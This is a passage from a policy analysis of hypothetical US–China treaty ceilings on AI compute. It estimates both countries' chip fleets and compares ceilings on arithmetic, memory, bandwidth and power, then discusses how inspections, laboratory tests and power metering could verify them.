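The true rate here is 67,000 ÷ 200,000, or about a third of a unit of bandwidth per unit of arithmetic. The surplus is therefore 200,000 × (1 − 0.33), or about 133,000 units, and the run finishes about 9% faster than before.

Other work gains more or loses. The figures below use the roofline model and assume that the party builds up to both of its new ceilings:

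| Share of arithmetic converted | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Generating text for few users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% slower | 3% faster | 5% faster |
| 20% | 20% slower | 9% faster | 20% faster |
| 33% | 33% slower | 11% faster | 33% faster |
| 75% | 75% slower | 20% slower | 75% faster |

Reinforcement learning runs fastest when the party converts a third of its arithmetic. Converting more slows it down because adjusting the model then takes too long. Generating text for few users needs so little arithmetic that a party could keep converting until generation was almost twice as fast.

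A limit on the share converted stops this, even if negotiators have badly misjudged the true rate:

Largest possible bandwidth = bandwidth ceiling + share convertible × arithmetic ceiling × agreed rate

With a 20% limit, the maximum is 1,200,000 units, so no job can run more than 20% faster than it would on a fleet at both original ceilings. A 5% limit caps that gain at 5%.

Negotiators could also lower the rate at which arithmetic converts to bandwidth. If each unit of arithmetic converted to only a quarter of a unit of bandwidth, a party that converted 20% of its arithmetic would run reinforcement learning about 1% slower and text generation 5% faster. As with an index, any rate above zero would still speed up text generation, because the party would be giving up arithmetic that text generation leaves idle.

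A party may also have unused allowance because it lacks the chips to fill it. Suppose its fleet has a million units of bandwidth but only 300,000 of arithmetic. It can give up 200,000 units of unused arithmetic allowance and add 200,000 units of actual bandwidth. Such a party would want conversion rights most, because it could use them without giving up any hardware. The other side should therefore treat 1,200,000 as the real bandwidth ceiling from the start. If it can't accept more than a million, the basic ceiling has to fall to 800,000, and a party that doesn't convert loses a fifth of its bandwidth allowance.

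### Acceptable terms or a reopened gap

Supporters of freedom to mix hardware can argue that a party would probably reject fixed ceilings that matched the other side's hardware, or demand ceilings of its own. A common total lets both governments accept the same limit and keep the hardware their industries make best. It also needs fewer amendments, because a party can change its mix as new chips arrive.

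Vladivostok supports this argument less than it seems to, because the ceilings were high. The Pentagon had planned to have 1,450 MIRVed missiles by 1983, so a limit of 1,320 cut its plan by only 9%. Aviation Week (1974) wrote that the accord let both countries do largely what they had already intended. America's top general favoured building up within the limits, according to The Press' *U.S. view of Vladivostok* (1974), and Ford spoke of an obligation to keep American forces up to the ceiling. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt expected the accord to hold Soviet forces well below intelligence forecasts, but both sides may have accepted it mainly because they gave up little. New START is better evidence, because the United States reduced its Minuteman force to 400 missiles to meet the treaty's limits and decided for itself where to make the cuts.

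The argument against this freedom is that a party will use it to move into whatever the agreement undercounts, which is the problem that several ceilings were supposed to solve. The example above shows this for memory bandwidth. A party that serves few users at a time gains from every unit it converts, and a single ceiling on total TPP would let it convert them without asking permission.

Freedom to mix hardware is therefore safe when the common total measures what the other side is worried about. For pretraining, that is mostly arithmetic, so letting each party choose its chips freely under a TPP total adds little risk, and a sublimit on large clusters can address the biggest training runs. Inference and reinforcement learning need a separate bandwidth ceiling, which parties should be able to exceed only slightly, if at all. A margin of 5 or 10% would give some relief to a party with unusual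 hardware, and would limit the damage if new chips or a change in how developers use them made the agreed rate wrong.

Larger conversion rights would make sense only if both parties' fleets did much the same mix of work and both parties used their full allowances. The true conversion rate would then be similar for both, and neither could trade unused arithmetic allowance for more of another quantity. But parties with such similar fleets would have little need to convert. The parties that most need freedom to mix have very different hardware, so a single fair rate is hardest to find for them.

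## How the same ceilings bind on American and Chinese fleets

American and Chinese companies own different chips in very different numbers. The American fleet has far more compute, while the Chinese fleet has more memory and uses more electricity per unit of compute. Identical ceilings would therefore stop the two sides at different points. In one example below, they allow the United States two and a half times as much compute as China.

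### The chips on each side

Chips' arithmetic speeds are easiest to compare in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, divides each chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. For chips that can't calculate with 8-bit numbers, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, it compares 16-bit speeds. The last three columns of the table show each chip's memory and links divided by its arithmetic speed.

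| Chip | Arithmetic (H100-equivalents) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links, both directions (TB/s) | GB per H100-equivalent | TB/s of memory per H100-equivalent | TB/s of links per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 80 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.27 | 180 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 79 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
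| Nvidia B300 | 2.27 | 288 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 127 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8.84 | 288 | 22.0 | 3.6 | 33 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 192 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 83 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.81 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 158 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.505 | 128 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 253 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.505 | 144 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 285 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960 (2027) | 1.01 | 288 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 285 | 9.5 | 2.2 |
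| Ascend 970 (2028) | 2.02 | 288 | 14.4 | 4.0 | 143 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the memory of the H100, H200 and B200. The 910C's figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and those for later Ascends come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, which reports Huawei's announced roadmap. The 960 and 970 are still planned. Rubin's arithmetic speed is inferred from Epoch AI, which expects Nvidia's per-chip lead over Huawei to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. That implies 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, and the table assumes half that speed at 8 bits.

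Huawei's newest chip, the 950, has less rated computing power than the 910C, which it replaces. Its two logic dies are about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because smaller dies have fewer defects on the less mature production lines of SMIC, China's leading chip foundry.

Huawei also splits the 950 into two versions because HBM is scarce in China. The 950PR, meant for reading prompts, probably uses a cheaper and slower memory called LPDDR. The 950DT, meant for generating text, gets the HBM. A treaty that capped only HBM would not cover the 950PR's memory, which makes up more than half of the memory in the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

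Power is better compared between whole systems, because a chip's power rating leaves out switches and other equipment. By the totals given earlier, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 uses about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 about 1.8. A working data centre in Inner Mongolia, which contains 910Cs and older 910Bs, uses slightly more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it supports 81,000 H100-equivalents with 170 megawatts of computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts each.

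Huawei's 950 chip can send and receive data at 2 terabytes per second at its own connection to the network, which seems high relative to its computing speed. But Huawei plans to join 8,192 of these chips in one system, and Epoch AI notes that traffic between distant chips would have to share narrower connections. Nvidia joins only 72 chips, but all of them can communicate at full speed at once.

Which side an interconnect ceiling favours would therefore depend on its wording. A limit of 1,000 chips per tightly linked system would force Huawei to split up its 8,192-chip system but wouldn't affect Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin system. Huawei's system has the arithmetic capacity of about 4,100 H100s, but Nvidia's, even with so few chips, has that of about 640. A limit of 2 terabytes per second per chip would instead allow Huawei's 950 and forbid Rubin. Interconnect can't be summed into a national total,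 so the calculations below cover only the other four quantities.

### Whose chips count

A Chinese company can rent American-owned chips in Malaysia, so a treaty has to specify whose total those chips count toward. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, which avoids counting a chip twice. This method works well for estimating what each side could still use if relations broke down, because the owner can cut off its customers.

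Counting chips only by owner would leave a gap, though, because chips owned by a Malaysian company would be in neither country's total, however many Chinese customers used them. A sensible rule would count each chip toward its owner's country if the owner is American or Chinese, and otherwise toward its main user's country. The United States would then have its own reason to limit rentals to Chinese companies, since American-owned chips rented to them would use up the American allowance. The November 2026 licensing rule already restricts the larger rentals.

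The Chinese total here omits rented chips, which Epoch AI's figures for ownership and smuggling both exclude. Including them wouldn't change which limits bind. Adding a million H100-equivalents of rented B200s would raise the Chinese fleet's total arithmetic capacity by about a third, and the fleet would still have almost twice as much memory per unit of arithmetic as the American one.

### The Chinese fleet

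China's total at the end of 2025 depends heavily on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips. It also estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. The world therefore had roughly 20 million, and China had slightly more than 1 million before counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggled chips at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. That median would be about a third of China's total, which implies a fleet of about 2 million.

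A separate estimate from customs records, also in *Geopolitics of AI*, puts the share of AI computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 at about 10%, which would again be about 2 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China 15% and the United States 75%, but its dataset covers only large installations, and American purchases have grown very quickly since.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The upper end of its confidence interval is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of Nvidia's output. Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. The rest depend on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year, on smuggled memory, or on the slower memory used in the 950PR.

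| Part of the Chinese fleet, end of 2026 | Arithmetic (million H100-equivalents) | Memory (million GB) | Bandwidth (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million Nvidia H20s | 0.21 | 134 | 5.6 |
| 910,000 Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs made by the end of 2025 | 0.61 | 97 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 million Ascends made in 2026 | 0.89 | 182 | 3.9 |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 0.66 | 53 | 2.2 |
| Other chips, such as the H800 | 0.52 | 42 | 1.7 |
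| Total | 2.9 | 508 | 15.8 |

The number of H20s comes from Epoch AI, which cites an analysts' estimate of about a million in 2024 and sales of $4.6 billion in spring 2025, or about 400,000 more at $11,400 each. The table treats a 910B as half a 910C and the last two groups as having the H100's proportions. "Other chips" is the amount needed to bring the total to 2 million at the end of 2025.

The H20s supply 7% of the arithmetic and 35% of the memory bandwidth. American export thresholds thus helped give China a fleet strong in memory and weak in arithmetic, which an agreement would now have to accommodate.

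The total could be about 2.2 million if no chips were smuggled, or about 5.5 million if smuggling and Huawei's output were at the top of their ranges, other Chinese chip makers added some 200,000, and Nvidia delivered a million H200s. A million is the largest figure that Epoch AI cites for H200 shipments to China. The central estimate leaves H200s out because deliveries are uncertain, but they could quickly change the total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

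### The American fleet

The calculation here uses 15 million H100-equivalents for the American fleet at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total, or about 14 million H100-equivalents, and smaller American owners add to that. Counting by location gives about the same figure, with 72% of the world's computing power in the United States.

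Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice the second quarter's total. If 72% of Nvidia's production and those two quarters of TPUs goes to the United States, the American fleet grows by almost 19 million. The other two quarters of TPUs, and chips from Amazon and AMD, would bring the increase to roughly 20 million and the fleet to 35 million. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way, which would put the fleet between 23 and 53 million. These totals are for chips shipped, and some of them won't be running by the end of the year.

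The Hopper, Blackwell and TPU chips sold outside China by late 2025 average about 94 gigabytes of memory and 3.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent. The bandwidth figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that all chips ever shipped total 68 to 75 million terabytes per second. The chips Nvidia is making in 2026 have only about 70 gigabytes and 2.8 terabytes per second per H100-equivalent, because Rubin's arithmetic performance has grown faster than its memory. Combining the older and newer chips gives the American fleet an average of about 80 gigabytes and 3.1 terabytes per second, nearly the proportions of an H100.

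| Quantity | American fleet | Chinese fleet | American ÷ Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (million H100-equivalents) | 35 | 2.9 | 12 |
| Memory (million GB) | 2,800 | 508 | 5.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 109 | 15.8 | 6.9 |
| Power (gigawatts) | 28 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

The power row assumes 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the United States and 2.0 for China. Even with the lowest estimate for the American fleet and the highest for the Chinese one, the American fleet has about four times as much arithmetic capacity. China's fleet would still have more memory per unit of arithmetic than the American one if it included 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents instead of 660,000, although its ratio would fall from 175 gigabytes per H100-equivalent to about 150.

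### Equal ceilings with American proportions

The binding limit is the one with the largest ratio of fleet total to ceiling. If that ratio is above 1, the party has to cut its fleet, and if it is 0.5, the party could double it.

Suppose the United States and China each agree to cap their fleets at 10 million H100-equivalents of arithmetic, and at the memory, bandwidth and power that an American fleet of that size would use.

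| Quantity | Ceiling for each party | American ratio | Chinese ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (million H100-equivalents) | 10 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Memory (million GB) | 800 | 3.5 | 0.64 |
| Memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 31 | 3.5 | 0.51 |
| Power (gigawatts) | 8 | 3.5 | 0.73 |

The United States would have to retire 71% of its fleet, and all four limits would bind it equally. China could keep its whole fleet and expand it by 38% before reaching the power limit, at 4 million H100-equivalents. It would then have 40% of America's arithmetic capacity, although both countries face the same limits. The gap would be smaller for generating text for few users, which depends on memory bandwidth, because China's 22 million terabytes per second would be 71% of the American total.

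China might reach the memory ceiling before the power ceiling. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents used over 10 gigawatts, or 0.67 kilowatts each, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That estimate covers only the chips, and a whole site uses about twice as much power. If the American fleet needed 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the power ceiling would be 13 gigawatts, and China would reach the memory ceiling first, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Memory becomes the first limit once the American figure is above about 0.9 kilowatts. Whether power or memory is the first limit, China would reach it well before the arithmetic ceiling.

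### Equal ceilings with Chinese proportions

Now keep the arithmetic ceiling at 10 million but set the others by the Chinese fleet's proportions.

| Quantity | Ceiling for each party | American ratio | Chinese ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (million H100-equivalents) | 10 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Memory (million GB) | 1,750 | 1.6 | 0.29 |
| Memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 55 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| Power (gigawatts) | 20 | 1.4 | 0.29 |

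Only the arithmetic ceiling would bind the American fleet. After the cut, that fleet would use 46% of its memory allowance, 56% of its bandwidth allowance and 40% of its power allowance. China's fleet could grow until it matched the American fleet in arithmetic, at which point it would have 77% more memory bandwidth.

The United States could narrow that gap by choosing which chips to retire. American companies would scrap their H100s before their H200s, which have more memory bandwidth for the same arithmetic speed. Later they could order chips with more memory. The spare allowances would give companies a reason to redesign chips in the way that produced the H20, though only up to the bandwidth ceiling.

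The two examples support the expectation that a power or memory ceiling binds China before an arithmetic ceiling does. The companion expectation, that an arithmetic ceiling binds the United States first, holds only when the other ceilings are loose by American standards. In absolute terms, the United States exceeds all these limits today because its fleet is much larger.

Washington would find an agreement more acceptable if it started from the existing American fleet. Equal ceilings of 35 million H100-equivalents, with American proportions, would stop American growth without requiring cuts. The power limit would then allow China 14 million H100-equivalents, almost five times its present fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about a million a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. Even under an optimistic assumption about China's memory industry, output would not reach 12 to 18 million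 a year until 2030. Memory supply would therefore limit China more than the treaty would for the rest of this decade, unless China could import chips or HBM in large numbers.

### What one more unit is worth

Negotiators might compromise on ceilings between the two sets of proportions: 10 million H100-equivalents, 1,300 million gigabytes, 45 million terabytes per second and 13 gigawatts. With its present mix of chips, the United States would stop at the arithmetic ceiling. China would run out of power at 6.5 million H100-equivalents. Raising each ceiling slightly would have these effects on how large a fleet each could have:

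| Addition to the ceiling | Gain for the United States | Gain for China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100-equivalents of arithmetic | 1 million H100-equivalents | None |
| 100 million GB of memory | None | None |
| 1 million TB/s of memory bandwidth | None | None |
| 1 gigawatt of power | None | 500,000 H100-equivalents |

Economists call these gains shadow prices. Raising an allowance helps only while that allowance is the binding limit. China's gains from extra power would stop at about 7.4 million H100-equivalents, when its fleet reached the memory ceiling, and America's gains from extra arithmetic would stop at 14.5 million, when its fleet reached the bandwidth ceiling.

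Given these numbers, each side would propose lowering the ceiling that mainly constrains the other. Lowering the power ceiling from 13 gigawatts to 8 would reduce China's maximum from 6.5 million H100-equivalents to 4 million and leave the American maximum unchanged. Lowering the arithmetic ceiling from 10 million to 6.5 million would reduce the American maximum by 35% and leave China's unchanged. American negotiators could present their proposal as a limit on energy use, and Chinese negotiators could present theirs as a limit on computing.

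The two countries would also disagree about how to measure arithmetic. The B300's TPP is calculated from its 4-bit speed and comes to 54,000, or 3.4 times the H100's. Measured by 8-bit speed, a B300 counts as only 2.3 H100s. Each B300 would therefore use up more of the American allowance under a TPP ceiling, while Huawei's 950 would count the same under either measure.

### Proportional ceilings

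Instead of equal ceilings, the two countries could accept ceilings set at the same percentage of what each has now. A freeze is the simplest version. Proportional ceilings fit both fleets at the start, so neither country has unused allowances or has to replace its hardware. Their main drawback for China is that they would make a 12-to-1 American advantage in arithmetic permanent.

The choice of date would matter a great deal. At the end of 2025 the ratio was about 7.5 to 1, so if negotiators had used that date, China would have had 12% of the two countries' combined arithmetic, against 8% a year later. Both governments would also have reason to build quickly before the count.

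If the parties wanted to use one percentage for every ceiling, they would have to choose which quantity to base it on. China has 8% of the combined arithmetic, 13% of the memory bandwidth, 15% of the memory and 17% of the power. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask for 17%, and an American one could fairly offer 8%.

Under equal ceilings, China would gain by hiding smuggled chips, because it would have them on top of its allowance. Under proportional ceilings, declaring them would raise its allowance but would mean admitting to purchases that broke American law. Estimates of the smuggled chips range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is a wide range compared with a total of 2.9 million, so the two governments could not simply take the baseline from published estimates.

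### Ceilings that offset one another

The parties could also accept unequal ceilings that favour each side in different quantities. For example, the United States could have the American-proportioned ceilings described above, while China could have ceilings of 5.6 million H100-equivalents of arithmetic, 980 million gigabytes of memory, 31 million terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 11.2 gigawatts of power. China would be allowed less arithmetic than the United States, more memory and power, and the same memory bandwidth.

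The table shows the largest fleets that each arrangement allows with the present mix of chips. The proportional example cuts both fleets by 71%.

| Arrangement | American arithmetic (million H100-equivalents) | Chinese arithmetic (million H100-equivalents) | American bandwidth (million TB/s) | Chinese bandwidth (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, American proportions | 10 | 4.0 | 31 | 22 |
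| Equal, Chinese proportions | 10 | 10 | 31 | 55 |
| Proportional cut | 10 | 0.8 | 31 | 4.5 |
| Offsetting | 10 | 5.6 | 31 | 31 |

Offsetting ceilings let each side point to something it gained. The United States would keep a lead of almost two to one in pretraining, and China would have parity in generating text for small batches. The 1972 missile freeze, with its unequal launcher numbers, was a rough bargain of this kind.

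American critics would probably object to the extra power. If China later obtained chips as efficient as Nvidia's, 11.2 gigawatts could run 14 million H100-equivalents. The arithmetic ceiling would still limit China to 5.6 million, so the extra power is safe as long as that ceiling stays in force and inspectors can check it. Giving China more power without an arithmetic ceiling would be much riskier for the United States.

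The size of the concession is harder to settle. Five million extra terabytes per second may be worth a lot to a country that mainly serves users and little to one that mainly trains new models. The equal bandwidth in this example is a political choice, and other negotiators could defend equal memory or equal arithmetic just as well. Offsetting ceilings still seem the most promising of the three for fleets this different, because each equal arrangement favours one country's chips and a proportional cut leaves China almost nothing to gain.

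### The next generation of chips

At first, all four ceilings in the first set (10 million H100-equivalents, 800 million gigabytes, 31 million terabytes per second and 8 gigawatts) bound the United States equally. If they stayed in force while both countries replaced their hardware, only the arithmetic ceiling would still bind the United States. It would reach that ceiling with only 1.1 million Rubin chips, which would use 41% of the memory allowance and about 80% of the bandwidth allowance. The chips would also use less than a fifth of the power allowance if Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell held for 8-bit arithmetic.

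China's binding limit would change too. The table gives the fleet size, in millions of H100-equivalents, at which China would reach each ceiling if it used only the chips named. Huawei hasn't published comparable power figures for these chips, so the table keeps the present 2 kilowatts.

| Chinese hardware | Memory ceiling | Bandwidth ceiling | Power ceiling | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
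| Present mix | 4.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 | Power |
| Ascend 960 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.0 | Memory |
| Ascend 970 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.0 | Power |

A move to the 960 would cut China's maximum arithmetic by 30%, because Huawei plans to give that chip a great deal of memory. Huawei could respond by installing less, as it already lists the 950DT with either 144 or 96 gigabytes at the same bandwidth. A fleet of 960s with half the planned memory would reach the bandwidth ceiling first, at 3.3 million H100-equivalents, so China would recover only part of the loss. With the 970, power would again be the binding limit, unless Huawei had made its chips at least 10% more efficient, in which case the limit would be bandwidth.

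Real fleets change more slowly than this because owners keep chips for several years, but the two countries' hardware is diverging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output has 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's HBM-based chips, and expects the ratio to reach about 9 in 2028. If negotiators reset the equal ceilings to Rubin's proportions, the memory ceiling would fall to about 326 million gigabytes. That would limit a Chinese fleet of 960s to at most 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 11% of the American maximum instead of 40%.

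The American proportions are hard to predict too. Nvidia first planned a terabyte of memory for Rubin Ultra, the version due after Rubin, but Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is scarce. Using Epoch AI's median estimate of the chip's arithmetic performance, the two versions would have 104 and 20 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's decision about how much memory to buy could therefore determine whether a memory ceiling binds.

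Under fixed ceilings, the United States could plan around a single binding limit, arithmetic, in both generations, while China's binding limit would move from power to memory and back within about two years. China would therefore have more reason to ask for regular revisions, or for a right to exchange a small part of one allowance for another. The United States would have less reason to agree, because China could use each revision to ask for more of whatever its newest chip used most.

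## What each added ceiling costs to verify

Published estimates are too rough for the United States and China to check each other's fleets, so the two governments would need declarations and inspections. Verifying any ceiling on a fleet's total starts with counting its chips, so much of the work comes with the first ceiling. Further ceilings add little work if they limit something the manufacturer fixes in each chip, such as memory, but much more if they limit something the owner can change, such as wiring.

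### Counting the chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors could count exported chips. The owner first submits an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks. Inspectors then visit and check the serial numbers of a random sample against the records. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits as highly effective but invasive, and too labour-intensive for routine use on every export.

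Sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the units at a site are fakes, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 10% are fakes, 29 checks give the same chance. A large data centre needs only slightly more checks than a small one with the same share of fakes.

Inspectors also have to confirm that the chips work. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors probe the equipment and look for tampered labels. Having a powered-on chip identify itself with its built-in cryptographic key is a stronger check, but it takes longer.

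### What each quantity adds

| Quantity | How inspectors could establish it | When they would have to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | Examine a few chips of each type and multiply by the count | A new chip type, or a change that unlocks more speed |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | The same, with a record of which memory version each chip has | A new version |
| Interconnect | Inspect the cables and switches at each site | Any rewiring |
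| Power | Read meters at each site | Continuously, with new baselines when cooling or other equipment changes |

If the two fleets contain a dozen chip types, verifying a ceiling on arithmetic requires a dozen specifications. Adding ceilings on memory capacity and memory bandwidth requires 24 more specifications, but no more visits to data centres. However, the inventory must distinguish between versions of the same chip. An owner who declared 100,000 of Huawei's 144-gigabyte 950DTs as the 96-gigabyte version would hide 4.8 million gigabytes of memory.

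Memory capacity is the easiest of these to test, because a laboratory can open the package and count the memory stacks. Arithmetic speed is harder to test because a speed test establishes only a minimum, and under a cap the owner has a reason to hide any additional speed. The laboratory would also have to examine the chip's design and calculate the peak from the number of arithmetic units and their clock speed.

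### Laboratory tests under the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 export rule is the best working model for testing several quantities at once. The exporter names an independent laboratory, which must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory can test a representative sample instead of every chip. It must confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in the package are no higher than the exporter declared. The exporter also declares peak power, but the rule doesn't name it among the figures the laboratory must confirm.

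The laboratory can't own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from it except its fee. It still has some reason to please exporters, because they choose which laboratory to use. BIS can counter this by revoking a laboratory's qualification.

BIS expects about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes per application. This excludes testing, for which BIS gives no estimate. But one laboratory tests all four specifications on the same sample, so testing the fourth should cost much less than testing the first.

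China could not accept this arrangement unchanged, and Washington would refuse the same terms if the roles were reversed. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do its tests there, and not be controlled by a Chinese company. BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to the more lenient review until it names another laboratory. If a treaty copied these terms, Huawei would have to send its chips to an American laboratory that the American government could dismiss, while China would have no matching right to test Nvidia's chips.

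The laboratory's work also ends when the chips leave the country. IAPS argues that BIS has almost no leverage over exported chips. Verifying a treaty would require testing chips already in use, including those a country made for itself.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to obtain them. An inspecting agency would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have to send in those chips within, say, 24 to 48 hours. They propose this to show that chips haven't left an authorised country, but a laboratory could also test the chips. Sending them in would add little to normal maintenance, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that operators already replaced about 0.45% of them each year.

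The two governments would also have to share control of the laboratory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to divide control of computers that analyse one side's secrets for the other. The inspecting side supplies and secures the equipment, and the inspected side controls what information leaves the building. A joint chip laboratory could work the same way if neither government could dismiss it alone.

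### Wiring

A laboratory can measure the speed of a chip's links, but not how an owner has connected them. A ceiling on cluster size or on a pod's outside link therefore needs inspection at every site. Scher and Thiergart suggest special network equipment with a physical switch between very slow and normal traffic, whose setting an inspector or camera can see. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the approved cables, and might need to enclose each pod in a metal cage to block hidden radio links.

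The proposal's example bandwidth limit is one megabit per second. Loading a model of 405 billion parameters at that speed would take about 75 days, so the proposal would allow owners to switch to fast links occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Each switch would need monitoring, and a million chips in pods of 128 would make more than 7,800 pods to monitor. An owner could also rewire a pod soon after an inspection, so random visits would have to be combined with permanent cameras.

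Scher and Thiergart still rate the method as highly feasible and less than two years from use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers limits on outside network equipment achievable in the near term but calls limits built into the chips speculative. He also finds no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would stop the largest training runs while allowing other large computing jobs. Scher and Thiergart's one megabit is only a partial answer, since they present it as an illustration and base it on serving text.

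*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checks where a data centre's clusters connect to the outside world, which would take fewer devices than checks at each chip or server. These checks could help enforce a limit on traffic between sites, but they wouldn't show whether an owner had joined several small clusters inside the building.

### Power

Power is the only one of the five quantities that inspectors can measure continuously from outside the computer room. Ansari considers this ready for use as a rough check, because data centres already meter their electricity. But a meter at the site's grid connection also counts cooling, lighting and ordinary servers, so a hot summer can push a site over its ceiling even if its chips haven't changed. The parties could meter the computing equipment separately, but there would then be more devices to protect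 against tampering.

A meter measures only the power a site uses, so an owner could switch off half the chips during the measurement period and run them all after leaving the treaty. Verifying a ceiling on installed capacity would also require inspecting transformers and backup generators.

### More checks, more false alarms

Every measurement has some error, so an honest party will occasionally fail a check. Suppose each of five checks has a 2% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent:

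Chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

With 100 sites inspected four times a year, one check would produce about 8 false alarms a year and five checks about 38. Each false alarm could lead to an accusation. The increase is smaller if the errors have a common cause, such as a mistake in the chip count that affects every total.

The parties could reduce false alarms by making each check less sensitive or by acting only when two checks fail, but either rule would let more false declarations through. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that a false declaration shifts a reading by three standard deviations.

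| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms in 400 honest inspections | Chance of catching one false figure | Chance of catching two false figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of five checks fails, at 2% each | 38 | 84% | 97% |
| Any of five checks fails, at 0.4% each | 8 | 64% | 87% |
| At least two of five checks fail, at 2% each | 2 | 6% | 70% |

The last rule almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses a party that misstates only one quantity. It is better to keep the checks sensitive and treat a single failure as a reason to ask questions. Baker and colleagues list steps for ambiguous findings, which range from requesting clarification and running a focused investigation to temporarily pausing a cluster or imposing a partial penalty.

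### Comparing power with the chip count

Some false declarations show up in two quantities at once. An owner who hides chips in a data centre also has to power them, so the power meter reading will no longer match the declared inventory.

Suppose a site declares 10,000 H100s and has a power ceiling of 15 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents use about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. If the owner has hidden 3,000 more in another hall, inspectors count 10,000 chips and the meter reads 13 megawatts. The site passes both checks because the visible chips match the declaration and the power is below the ceiling. But 13 megawatts for 10,000 chips is 1.3 kilowatts each, 30% more than expected.

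Whether that difference is convincing depends on how much power per chip varies among honest sites. The table assumes this variation has a standard deviation of 8% when the meter covers the whole site and 3% when it covers only the computing equipment. It again assumes a 2% false-alarm rate.

| Undeclared chips | Meter reading at one kilowatt per chip (megawatts) | Caught by a whole-site meter | Caught by a meter on computing equipment |
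|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.5 | 8% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 21% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 67% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 13 | 96% | Almost 100% |

The 8% and 3% are invented for the example. Ansari notes that no published study gives false-alarm rates for detecting AI training from power use, so the parties would have to measure normal variation at real sites before relying on this check.

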